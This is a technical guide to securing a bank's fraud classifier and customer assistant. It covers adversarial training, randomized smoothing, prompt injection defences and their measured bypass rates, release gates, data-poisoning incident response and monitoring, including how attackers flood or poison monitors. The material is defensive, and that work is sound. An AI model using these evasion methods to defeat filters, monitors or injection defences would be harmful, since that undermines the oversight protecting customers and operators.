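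Making a model more resistant to one kind of change can also make it less resistant to another. Croce and colleagues tested four models on CIFAR-10 photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4 per cent correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across different kinds of image damage, but the maker of a pedestrian detector can't ignore fog, which is far more common than pedestrians wearing clothes designed to fool the detector.

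### A certificate from random noise

A score under AutoAttack shows only that four particular attacks failed. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It works as follows:

1. The software makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
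2. The model classifies every copy, and the most common answer becomes the output.
3. From the count, the software calculates p, a number that the leading class's true share of the votes almost certainly exceeds.
4. If p is above one half, it certifies the answer within the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For 0.9 it gives 1.28, because 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. The theorem that gives the radius comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

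Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that 925 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. The software can be more than 99 per cent confident that the true share is at least 0.9, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the leading class's share falls to

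Φ(1.28 − d/σ).

At a distance of 0.25 it is still at least 78 per cent, and this minimum doesn't fall to 50 per cent until 0.64. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to very large networks. Like the certificates against poisoning, this one doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the input, so p falls. The method is also slow because each decision here takes 1,000 classifications. The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 1,000 classifications agree, one can be 99.9 per cent confident only that the true share is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies in full agreement, the radius would be 1.91.

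The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it is a poor measure of what a person would notice. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If they run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change all of them by about 0.012, or 3 steps on the 255-step scale. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows less than half a step per value. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1.73, well outside the certified radius. A sticker on a road sign, a slight rotation and a modest change in brightness also fall well outside it, though none of them would confuse a driver.

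The distance between fraud records depends on the units. If the engineers divide every amount by 200 dollars, a radius of 0.64 means that changing the amount alone by less than 128 dollars can't turn a refusal into an approval. If they divide by 100 dollars, the same radius covers only changes of less than 64 dollars. A thief who wanted 900 dollars may be happy with 400, and that change of 500 dollars is outside the radius in both cases. Merchant types are harder to handle because they have no natural distance. Engineers often give each type its own column containing 0 or 1, which makes switching from electronics to groceries a change of 1.41, also outside the radius.

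The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents smoothing as a general method and adapts it to false training labels. A bank could try noise that randomly swaps merchant types, but the certificate would need a different formula.

### Why a test must adapt to the defence

Most defences have no certificate, and a weak test can make a useless defence look excellent. In late 2020, RobustBench listed four published defences, two of them from major conferences, that correctly classified between 89 and 94 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs but at most 1.35 per cent of manipulated ones.

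A common reason that tests overstate a defence is that it breaks the attacker's tool without removing the weakness. Suppose a bank rounds its classifier's fraud score to the nearest 0.05 and then tests the classifier with projected gradient descent (PGD). A tiny change to a payment almost never changes the rounded score, so the gradient is zero, PGD doesn't move, and the test finds no successful attack. Yet payments altered to fool the classifier before rounding was added would still get through. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the rounding, would calculate the gradient from the unrounded score or from a copy of the model. Sharma and colleagues list another group of defences, which transform an input to remove the attacker's changes, and these can mislead a tester in the same way.

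Croce and colleagues address this by restricting which models they admit. A model must have usable gradients, give the same answer each time for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. They argue that a standard attack is mostly reliable on such models, but they still invite adaptive attacks on individual ones. Randomized smoothing breaks the requirement for consistent answers, though they acknowledge that methods with a proof of robustness are an exception to the usual problem.

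Software can catch some misleading test results. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens a model before the main test and compares attacks that use gradients with attacks that only send queries. If the query attacks do much better, the gradients are probably misleading, because an attacker with more information should not do worse. Auto-ART also measures the size of input changes in three ways, since a model hardened against small changes to every pixel may fail when a few pixels change a lot.

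No automated attack on language models is as reliable as PGD is on images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12, although the original tests of most of the defences had found success rates near zero. Those tests had mostly reused fixed lists of known attacks or run generic automated ones.

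The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. On a smaller set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants together succeeded every time. A bank that relies on an automated scan of its assistant should therefore also pay people to attack it and should tell those people how its defences work.

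Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who can revise a text many times, so their attack success rates don't predict how often a single hostile email would work. They justify the assumption by arguing that a defence isn't secure if a day's work on rented processors can break it. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so small differences between the rates mean little.

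### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection resembles an old attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a form and the software runs it. Developers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can never act as a command. A language model has no such separation. If a bank uses one to answer customers, the model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's question and any attached letter as one sequence of tokens, and a sentence in the letter can influence it just as the bank's own sentences do.

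One defense is to train the model to distinguish instructions from data. StruQ, short for structured queries, trains it to ignore instructions in the part of the input that developers mark as data. Another defense is to put a filter in front of the model, usually a smaller model that classifies each text as safe or unsafe. Developers can also add reminders to the prompt. Nasr and colleagues tested all these approaches, and the table shows how often their adaptive attacks succeeded.

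| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

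Against a fixed list of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1 per cent, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2 per cent. The training defences probably failed for the same reason that one-step adversarial training did on images, which is that they had learned from attacks prepared largely in advance and the adaptive attacks were different. Full adversarial training, with a fresh search for attacks on every batch, is much harder for text. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, so there is no good equivalent of PGD to use in training.

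Filters are easy to add to a model that the bank can't retrain, and they stop careless attackers. But many of the texts that got past them looked like ordinary office messages, and a filter strict enough to catch those would also block honest customers. If the bank's assistant receives 50,000 messages a day and the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises 500 false alarms a day. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem in these tests.

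These measurements date from October 2025, and newer models and filters may do better. The bank should run its own adaptive test on the versions it plans to use, and repeat it when a supplier updates them.

Restricted permissions limit the damage when the model follows an injected instruction. The bank could let the assistant read only the logged-in customer's records, send messages only to her, and prepare payments that she must confirm on a separate screen. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, so no wording in a letter can change them, and conventional access tests can check them. If an injected instruction makes the model request another customer's statement, the request fails.

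Permissions don't make the assistant's answers trustworthy. A hidden instruction could still make it tell the customer to call a fraudster's number. Each restriction also removes something useful, and customers who see ten confirmation screens a week will stop reading them. The bank can reduce these drawbacks by tightening permissions only after the assistant has read text from outside, such as an uploaded letter, and keeping them looser when it has read only the customer's question.

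If an assistant can move money or open private records, developers should limit its permissions first, because those limits still hold after an attacker has fooled the model. Training and filters can then reduce how often attackers fool it. A filter may be enough for an assistant that only answers general questions about opening hours and fees, since an attacker has little to gain.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

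Some security practitioners object that this research addresses an attacker who hardly exists, because criminals rarely calculate gradients. They buy stolen cards, try small payments, hold up altered photographs or write persuasive messages, and they don't care whether a change stays below a research limit such as 8/255. Some fraud classifiers also consist of decision trees, which have no useful gradient. On this view, a bank that gives up several points of accuracy for a better score under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks is protecting itself against attacks that occur mainly in the laboratory.

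The usual reply is that the gradient is one way to measure the weakness, and attackers can find it in other ways. Altered inputs often transfer from one model to another. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated altered digits on one network and showed them to a second, undefended one, which misclassified 40.9 per cent of them. The weights of many language models are also public, so anyone can calculate their gradients. Testing with PGD is quick and cheap, whereas waiting for criminals to find the weakness by trial and error costs money.

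Results from Mądry and colleagues suggest that a hardened model's accuracy under attack still depends heavily on the attacker's access. Their hardened CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8 per cent against an attacker who had its weights. It scored 64.2 per cent when the attacker calculated the altered photographs on a separately trained copy of the hardened network. When the copy had only ordinary training, the score was 86.0 per cent, almost the same as with no attack. A bank that keeps its model file secret and limits queries can therefore expect better results than in a PGD test that uses the model's weights, though it shouldn't count on the file staying secret.

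For language models, the objection is partly right but not reassuring. Nasr and colleagues say that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks, so a test that relies on gradients would be too easy for a model to pass.

The objection is strongest against the usual choice of S. A classifier can resist tiny changes to every fact and still approve a thief who splits one large purchase into five. The bank can keep the idea of a search but use changes that thieves actually make:

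1. It takes 1,000 confirmed frauds that the classifier currently blocks.
2. Investigators list what a thief could alter, such as the amount, the type of merchant and the hour, and how much each change would cost him.
3. A program tries combinations of these changes on each payment. It sees only "approve" or "decline", and it stops after as many attempts as the bank would allow before freezing the card.
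4. The bank counts the frauds that get through and adds up their value.

The value of the frauds that evade a classifier can matter more than their number. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 frauds get through, but only after the average amount has fallen from 900 dollars to 60. The classifier misses 30 per cent of the frauds, but the thieves collect only 18,000 dollars of the 900,000 they first tried to take, or 2 per cent.

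Engineers can take the fraudulent payments that were altered to get past the classifier and add them to the next training set, labelled as fraud. The more those payments resemble ordinary shopping, the more honest customers' payments the retrained classifier will reject.

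## Release checks in the build pipeline and how defences interact

Each time the bank retrains its fraud classifier, the weights change, so earlier test results no longer apply. The build pipeline has to test every new version and block any that fails. Engineers call this automated check a release gate.

### One version from code to live payments

Version 41 of the classifier might begin when an engineer changes the training code to include the age of the customer's phone. During integration, before the change is merged into the shared code, a static analyser checks the source code and a dependency scanner checks the list of libraries. OpenSSF recommends an isolated build system for this stage and warns that finished packages can contain sensitive information, such as passwords.

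Conventional scanners miss many mistakes in machine learning code. Besides an inadequate evaluation script, OpenSSF lists training code that does not normalise its inputs (put them on a common scale) and an unsafe method of saving a model, which the usual rules may not flag. The bank can fill some of these gaps itself by writing a rule that rejects any code that loads a pickle file, and by testing the evaluation script on a useless classifier that approves every payment. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, this classifier is 99.9 per cent accurate, so a script that measures only accuracy will pass it.

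OpenSSF also describes backdoors in a model's architecture, which are extra layers that do nothing until a trigger appears. These are probably easier to find than backdoors in the weights, because the pipeline can compare the model's layers with an approved list.

The training job reads the dataset, its lineage records and the settings, and should not start if any hash fails to match. When training ends, the pipeline compares the new model with a signed reference model from the experimentation stage, as OpenSSF recommends. If both models were trained with the same inputs, a large difference in behaviour could mean that someone has tampered with the pipeline.

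The weights then go to the registry, where the pipeline scans the file, measures accuracy on held-back payments, and tests for backdoors, leakage and weakness against altered inputs. The accuracy test should use payments newer than the training data, because the model will have to classify future payments, but the leakage audit needs held-back payments from the same period as the training data.

At deployment, the payment system checks the signature and the approvals. It should also reject any version older than the one it is running, since OpenSSF points out that an old model may have known weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues require a staged release with a performance check at each stage, so version 41 might screen 1 per cent of payments on its first day.

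| Stage | What the checks read | What blocks the version | Who may override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Code, libraries, configuration, list of layers | A serious vulnerability, an exposed password or an unapproved layer | A security engineer, if attackers can't reach the vulnerable code |
| Training | Data hashes, lineage records, settings, reference model | A wrong hash, or behaviour far from the reference | Nobody for a wrong hash; a data scientist and a security engineer together for unusual behaviour |
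| Registry | Weights, held-back payments, results of attacks | A failed or incomplete file scan, or a score below the limit | Nobody for the file scan; a data scientist and a security engineer together for the score |
| Deployment | Signature, approvals, version number | A bad signature, a missing approval or an older version | Nobody for a bad signature; the head of incident response, to restore an approved earlier version |

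The last column shows only one possible arrangement. OpenSSF wants the person responsible for security testing to sign a pipeline before deployment, but doesn't say who may overrule a failed check. Zhang and colleagues require both a data scientist and a security engineer to approve each version of a model, which at least prevents the person who trained it from releasing it alone.

Nobody should be able to overrule a bad signature, because no business reason makes the file genuine, but a low score can sometimes be overruled. If a new type of fraud costs the bank 50,000 dollars a day and version 41 is the first to catch it, blocking that version for scoring one percentage point below a limit could cost more than releasing it. Whoever makes the exception should record their reasons and set an expiry date, perhaps two weeks later, so that the exception doesn't become the new limit.

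### How much a pass mark proves

A conventional test usually gives the same result every time. If a program blocks one customer from seeing another's balance today, the same program should do so tomorrow. A model's score against attacks, however, is an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll.

Suppose the bank requires each version to resist at least 80 per cent of 500 test attacks, and version 41 resists exactly 400. The usual 95 per cent interval for its true rate, the share it would resist if the bank could run every attack of the same kind, is

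p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the measured share and n the number of attacks. Here the interval is 3.5 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 76.5 to 83.5 per cent.

The gate will therefore misclassify some versions whose true rate is near the limit. A version with a true rate of 78 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 82 per cent has about an 11 per cent chance of failing. Monthly retraining repeats the test 12 times a year. If every version had a true rate of 78 per cent and the results were independent, the chance of at least one passing in a year would be about 86 per cent. If every version had a true rate of 82 per cent, the gate would probably block at least one good version a year.

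Automatic retries make bad releases more likely. An engineer can rerun a failed training job and get a slightly different model. If the true rate is 78 per cent, five attempts give a better than even chance of at least one pass. The people who approve a release should see every failed attempt as well as the one that passed.

The bank can set a higher pass mark to allow for chance. If it wants at most a 5 per cent risk of passing a version whose true rate is below 80 per cent, it should require about 415 successes out of 500, or 83 per cent. It could also run more attacks, but the interval shrinks only with the square root of their number, so an interval of one point either way takes about 6,150 attacks. That number is practical for automated attacks on a small classifier, but far too high when people write attacks on the bank's assistant by hand.

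The attacks also need to be reasonably different from one another. If the bank makes its 500 attacks by altering 50 payments in ten ways each, they may provide little more information than 50 separate attacks. The interval would then be about 11 points either way.

Rare events cause a similar problem. At one fraud per thousand payments, a month of 167,000 payments contains only 167 frauds. If the classifier misses three of them, its measured miss rate is 1.8 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 0.4 to 5 per cent. The bank would need to pool several months of fraud to test a limit of 2 per cent reliably.

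The bank can more easily tell whether version 41 is worse than version 40, because it can run both on the same 500 attacks and count those on which they differ. Suppose version 41 fails on 30 attacks that version 40 resisted, and resists 15 on which version 40 failed, a net loss of 3 percentage points. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. If the bank had tested each version on a different set of 500 attacks, the interval for the difference would have been about 5 points either way, and a 3-point loss would have been within the range expected by chance.

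Adding gates also increases false alarms. If ten independent checks each wrongly stop 5 per cent of good versions, together they stop about 40 per cent. The bank could let a few important measures block a release and treat the others as warnings for the approvers.

These calculations assume that the reported score is genuine, but someone could misreport it or tune the classifier to a test set they had already seen. For safety-critical systems, OpenSSF suggests running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. This keeps the test data hidden from staff and produces a signed statement that links the model, the test dataset and the score. The deployment software then accepts only models that score above a threshold. The test dataset must still cover most of the situations the model will meet, and if an attacker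 has poisoned it, the signed score will be misleading.

### Four defences on a pedestrian detector

A gate that tests for attacks is useful only if a team can build a model that passes it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the pedestrian detector from their threat analysis. They used CityPersons, a set of street photographs from 27 German cities, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation.

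They tested three attacks, separately and in combination:

- Data poisoning gave each pedestrian label a 10 per cent chance of having its marked centre moved onto something else, such as a tree.
- FGSM, the one-step attack, altered the images with an ε of 0.03.
- DeepFool repeatedly estimated the smallest change that would push an image across the nearest boundary between two answers, then went 3 per cent further.

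Against these, they combined four defences:

- CutMix cuts patches from training images and pastes them into others, along with their labels, to dilute the effect of poisoned examples.
- Early stopping ends training when the results on validation images have not improved for a set number of passes through the data.
- Adversarial training adds images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD).
- Model distillation transfers what one model has learned to another, which the researchers expected to make the result more robust.

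The researchers measured the log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the shares of pedestrians missed at nine false-alarm rates, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. Several rates are used because a detector can miss fewer pedestrians by reporting more doubtful shapes, but it then raises more false alarms. A lower score is better. The table shows the results, in per cent, for pedestrians who are at least 65 per cent visible and more than 50 pixels tall.

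| Attack | No defences | All four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 |

The defences worsened performance by 1.5 percentage points when there was no attack and improved it by 9 to 39 points when there was one. They helped less with pedestrians who were largely hidden. Poisoning raised the miss rate for this group from 39.8 to 48.2 per cent, and the defences lowered it only to 44.7 per cent.

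The defences may worsen performance on ordinary images more than the table suggests. In a separate comparison, apparently without attacks, the miss rate settled at 11.3 per cent with no defence, 16.4 per cent with adversarial training at the strength used for the table, and 23.7 per cent at double that strength. The strongest setting also took 450 passes through the data to settle, up from 290. In use, the protected system took 47 milliseconds per image, compared with 39 for the unprotected one. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 11 centimetres in the extra 8 milliseconds.

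A gap as large as that between 35.6 and 14.9 is unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. For example, the undefended detector missed 42.8 per cent of small pedestrians under FGSM alone and 38.9 per cent under FGSM and poisoning together. Adding a second attack is unlikely to help the detector, so a difference of four points may be noise.

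A more serious weakness is that none of the attacks adapted to the defences. The researchers trained the detector on images altered by PGD, then tested it with FGSM, which is usually weaker. They report no test with PGD, or with an attacker who knew about the four defences and tried to get around them. The defended miss rates are therefore best treated as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

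With 15 per cent of labels poisoned, the miss rate was about 22 per cent with all four defences, 30 per cent with early stopping and adversarial training, 35 per cent with CutMix alone and 40 per cent with distillation alone. But in some tests, early stopping and adversarial training matched or beat all four, so a team with little time could reasonably begin with those two.

### Eighty per cent of what?

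Zhang and colleagues turned their results into a release policy that requires a model to keep at least 80 per cent of its baseline performance under FGSM and DeepFool, at the attack strengths in the table, before it goes into production. The policy does not define performance, and their own detector passes or fails depending on the definition.

The defended detector's miss rate is 11.4 per cent without an attack and 14.9 per cent under FGSM. If performance means one minus the miss rate, the detector keeps 0.851 / 0.886, or 96 per cent, of its performance under attack and passes comfortably. It fails if performance is measured by the ratio of the miss rates, because it then keeps only 11.4 / 14.9, or 77 per cent.

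| Attack on the defended detector | Miss rate | Kept, using one minus the miss rate | Kept, using the ratio of miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.9% | 96% | 77% |
| DeepFool | 18.1% | 92% | 63% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 22.8% | 87% | 50% |

Under the first definition, the gate would not block the model until its miss rate had risen from 11.4 to about 29 per cent. Under the second, it would block the model at just over 14 per cent. The first is surely too lenient for a car. If the policy covered poisoning, the gate would even pass the undefended detector after that attack, although the detector's miss rate had more than doubled.

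The ratio also depends on the baseline. Measured against the undefended detector's 9.9 per cent, it drops from 77 to 66 per cent under FGSM, so a team could improve its score by choosing a worse baseline. The results for largely hidden pedestrians show that this can happen unintentionally. The defended detector was already poor at finding them, missing 41.2 per cent without an attack. It missed 45.2 per cent under FGSM, so it passes, having kept 91 per cent of its performance even by the stricter definition.

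An absolute limit for each group of pedestrians avoids these problems. The rule should also specify the attack, its settings, the number of images and how to account for chance variation. If the limit for clearly visible pedestrians were 15 per cent, the detector's 14.9 per cent under FGSM would be too close to the limit to judge without a confidence interval.

### Defences that interfere with each other

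The four defences on the pedestrian detector worked reasonably well together, but some other combinations do not. For example, a watermark that makes a model give special answers to a secret set of inputs is technically a backdoor, so a tool that removes backdoors may also remove the watermark.

Sharma and colleagues built a framework, Landseer, to find such conflicts by experiment. It packages each defence so that it can run before, during or after training, or at deployment. It then tests different combinations, measuring accuracy and the strength of each defence, and compares the results with those for the same combination minus one defence. It treats a change of less than 2 per cent as negligible and one of more than 5 per cent as severe. When it finds a conflict in a large combination, it looks for the smallest combination with the same conflict.

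Eleven of the papers in the survey had no public code, and the code for another six failed because of bugs that Sharma and colleagues couldn't fix. They tested more than 700 combinations of the remaining defences on CIFAR-10 photographs with a small neural network.

The researchers compared their findings with earlier work on 15 pairs of defences. Eight pairs conflicted, and six of those involved protection against altered inputs. The table gives most of the results. Fingerprinting here means recognising a copied model from its natural characteristics, such as the boundaries it draws between classes.

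| Defence | Conflicted with | No conflict with |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Backdoor removal, watermarking, fingerprinting, explanation tools, differential privacy at deployment | None of the pairs compared |
| Differentially private training | Hardening after training, fingerprinting | Outlier removal before training, backdoor removal, explanation tools |
| Watermarking | Adversarial training, backdoor removal | Explanation tools |
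| Backdoor removal | Adversarial training, watermarking | Differentially private training, fingerprinting, explanation tools |

Some combinations of defences worked better than the individual defences. Removing outliers from the data before adversarial training "severely improved" both defences, in the framework's terms. This makes sense because adversarial training on a bad record reinforces a wrong answer.

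The order of two defences can also matter. When Sharma and colleagues swapped outlier removal and watermarking, both of which run before training, watermark detection changed by more than 5 per cent in some combinations. This is probably because watermarked examples look unusual, so an outlier filter that runs after watermarking removes some of them. Conventional pipelines have fewer problems of this kind. For example, a dependency scanner and a static analyser usually produce the same reports in either order, since neither changes the code.

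Conflicts between defences are difficult to predict without experiments. An earlier method for doing so predicted no conflict between adversarial training and backdoor removal, but its developers' own experiments found one, and Sharma and colleagues later confirmed it. Their results also contradicted earlier claims about three other pairs of defences, possibly because the studies used different tools, models or data. A conflict between two particular tools therefore doesn't prove that all tools of the same types will conflict.

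The weaker findings also need caution. Sharma and colleagues accepted a defence as reproduced if its results were within 3 per cent of the published ones, because training runs normally vary by about that much. Yet they counted changes above 2 per cent as interference. A change of between 2 and 3 per cent could therefore be ordinary variation, unless it persists over several runs. They also tested only one small network on one set of photographs, so the results may not hold for a fraud classifier and provide little evidence about language models.

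### Hardening and privacy

The conflict between adversarial training and privacy probably matters most to the bank, since its training data consists of customers' payments. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) measured it by running membership inference attacks on models protected by six defences against altered inputs. The attacker's advantage was up to 4.5 times as large as on undefended models.

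Advantage is the attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If an attack correctly identifies 55 per cent of training records and mistakes 45 per cent of other records for training records, its advantage is 10 percentage points. A 4.5-fold increase would raise that to 45 points, for example with rates of 72.5 and 27.5 per cent. These rates are illustrative, and 4.5 was the largest increase in the study, so a typical defence would raise the advantage by less.

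This happens because the defences train a model to keep its answer the same for every small change to a training record, which gives that record more influence over the boundary between classes. This widens the difference between how the model treats training records and new ones, which an attacker can detect. The study also found that a model's capacity, roughly its size, affected how much it leaked. This is awkward because larger models generally gain more from adversarial training.

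Differential privacy would limit the leak, but it and adversarial training interfere with each other. One explanation Sharma and colleagues cite is that combining altered inputs with clipped gradients makes the model less accurate on new data. The bank may have to decide whether leakage or evasion is the greater risk. If merchants see only "approve" or "decline" and each query requires a real payment, leakage may be the smaller risk, and moderate adversarial training could be worthwhile. For a model that predicts illness from patients' records, putting privacy first is more likely to be right.

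Whatever it chooses, the bank has to run the leakage audit on the hardened classifier, because an audit done before hardening describes a different model from the one it releases. Any other step that changes the weights, such as backdoor removal or a final round of fine-tuning, also makes earlier test results out of date. The simplest safeguard is to store the hash of the tested weights with every result, so that the registry can reject results whose hash doesn't match the model being released.

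The time needed to test all combinations of defences grows quickly. Five optional defences give 32 combinations even if the order doesn't matter, which at three hours each is four days of computing. Landseer saves some of this time by reusing steps that several combinations share. A faster method is to train the classifier once with all five defences and once without each of them, which takes six runs, or 18 hours. If a score improves when the bank leaves out a defence, that defence is interfering with another. If nothing changes, the defence may be unnecessary. However, two defences can each make up for the loss of the other, so the bank should remove defences one at a time and test again after each removal.

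## Monitoring, incident response and repair

Release tests cover only the attacks the bank thought of. Once version 41 of the fraud classifier is screening live payments, staff have to watch for the others. They also need a plan in case version 41 turns out to have been trained on poisoned data.

### What to log

An ordinary server log records when each request arrived, where it came from, how long the answer took and whether there was an error. A successful evasion attack looks normal in such a log, because the thief sends a valid payment and gets a prompt reply. OpenSSF therefore recommends also tracking the model's performance, its usage, details of each request, and errors in inputs and outputs. For each payment, the bank could record:

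- the account, card and device
- the facts that the classifier used, or a summary of them
- the score, the threshold and the decision
- the hash of the weights, which leads through the lineage records to the training data
- the final label, once the period for disputes has passed

The model's hash is easy to leave out of the log, but two versions of the model run side by side during a staged release, and without the hash nobody can tell which one approved a payment. For the customer service assistant, the log should also include the prompt version, the documents the assistant read and the actions it requested.

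Some attacks show up only across several queries from one account. A thief looking for the largest amount that passes might try 800 dollars, then 400, 600, 500 and 550. Each payment looks normal alone, but few honest customers would make that sequence of payments. Someone copying the model might send payments that cover the range of every input evenly. Staff can search the logs for accounts with many near-identical queries, many scores close to the threshold, or far more refusals than usual. This can catch a patient attacker who stays below the query limit, but a membership test may need only one query and so leave no pattern.

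These logs also create a privacy risk. The bank has to keep payment records anyway, but customers may tell the assistant about an illness or a divorce, and an intruder could steal the log of those messages. WhyLogs, a free tool that OpenSSF recommends, stores statistical profiles of the data. A profile can show that messages became longer in March, but staff can't search it for a trigger phrase they discover in October. One compromise is to keep full messages under separate access rules for 90 days, or longer if they are flagged, and then keep only the profiles. The bank then couldn't trace some of the damage from an attack it discovered late.

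### Why drift is weak evidence of an attack

Drift detection compares recent data with data from a reference period. The bank can apply it to the payments themselves, to the classifier's scores or to its accuracy, although accuracy figures arrive late because disputes take weeks. One common measure, the population stability index, divides payments into groups and computes

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

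where pᵢ is the share of payments in group i during the reference period and qᵢ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves attention and one above 0.25 is a major change.

Suppose the bank uses just two groups, payments below 5 dollars and all others. Over a year, the patient fraud ring raised the share of small payments from 12 to about 13 per cent. The index is then 0.0009, less than a hundredth of the level that deserves attention, so the attack does not set off the alarm. If the city's buses start accepting cards and the share rises from 12 to 25 per cent, the index is 0.12, and this harmless change does set it off. Lowering the alarm level enough to catch the ring would also flag every holiday and sale.

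Staff need other evidence to find the cause of drift. If the extra small payments come from thousands of long-standing customers, the buses are a likely explanation. If they come from ten accounts opened in the same month, someone should look at those accounts. The bank can also run each new version of the classifier on a fixed set of trusted payments, so that any shift in their scores comes from the model. OpenSSF wants subject experts to take part in such investigations, because an anomaly can be a real event or an attack.

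### A hundred attacks in ten million messages

A detector that examines individual messages could find attacks too small to cause drift. The assistant receives 50,000 messages a day, or 10 million in 200 days. Suppose that 100 of these are attacks, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages. It raises

0.99 × 100 = 99 real alerts and 0.01 × 9,999,900 ≈ 100,000 false ones.

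Only about one alert in a thousand is real. At two minutes per alert, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to check them all. Catching every attack would add just one real alert. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before half the alerts were real. Malware scanners may come close to that because they can match known code, which a detector can't do with a persuasive sentence in a customer's letter.

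Grouping alerts by account helps a great deal if the attacker uses only one account. Suppose 500,000 customers send 20 messages each, and staff investigate only accounts with at least four alerts. If false alarms are independent, about 21 honest customers will reach four alerts by chance, while an attacker who sends all 100 messages from one account will have about 99. In practice, false alarms cluster on customers who write in an unusual way, so more honest customers will reach four. An attacker who spreads the messages over 50 accounts will mostly stay below four alerts per account.

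Alerts on the assistant's attempted actions are often more useful than alerts on its inputs. For example, blocked requests by the assistant for another customer's statement should be rare enough for staff to investigate every one.

An attacker can also deliberately make the false-alarm problem worse. Besides the harmless but extreme inputs that lead staff to ignore alerts, OpenSSF describes an attacker who sends so many queries that the monitoring system reaches its processing limit and drops some events. The bank can limit how many alerts each group of accounts can add to the queue, store events before analysing them, and raise an alert when the system drops events.

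Crafted events can also poison a monitor that retrains on live data, as in OpenSSF's earlier example. The bank can apply its training data controls to the monitor and keep an old version, which is no longer retrained, running beside the new one. If only the old version raises an alert, somebody should find out why. Replaying a set of known attacks after each retraining would also show whether the monitor still recognises them.

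### Following an incident

Suppose the data company that sells the bank 20,000 labelled payments a month reports that an employee has been selling false labels for eight months. The bank trained versions 34 to 41 of its fraud classifier on this data. Zhang and colleagues assign incident response to a specialist they call a SecMLOps engineer, who might lead the following steps.

1. **Contain.** The engineer stops automatic retraining and blocks new files from the supplier. The bank can't simply switch the classifier off, as it might disconnect an infected server, because payments would then go unscreened. Instead, it adds temporary rules and sends more payments to investigators. It also preserves the weights, data and logs. OpenSSF advises that pipelines never delete or replace original data, which keeps the evidence intact.
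2. **Identify what is affected.** The lineage records lead to the eight versions. The engineer also looks for less obvious descendants, such as a smaller model trained on the classifier's answers, or a test set that includes purchased payments. Running logged payments through versions 33 and 41 and comparing the decisions can show which frauds the poisoning let through.
3. **Roll back.** Version 33 returns to service. The deployment gate normally rejects older versions, so the head of incident response has to authorise this. Version 33 has also missed eight months of new fraud patterns, so the temporary rules stay.
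4. **Clean the data.** The purchased files contain 160,000 labels. Rechecking them at a minute each would take one person well over a year. Removing all of them costs the bank many of the rare frauds it bought the files for. It could remove them now and restore records as investigators confirm their labels.
5. **Retrain and retest.** The new version goes through every release gate, plus a test on payments like those the employee was protecting. The test labels must come from another source, or the classifier could pass by repeating the employee's false answers.

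Rollback fails if the earlier versions share the poisoned data. If investigators later find that the employee started two years ago, version 33 was trained on his labels too, and the bank has replaced one poisoned model with another. Rollback also fails if the bank fine-tuned every version of its assistant from one downloaded model with a backdoor. Old software can also contain the flaw, but a team can usually check the old code for it, whereas the bank has to rely on its lineage records to date the poisoning.

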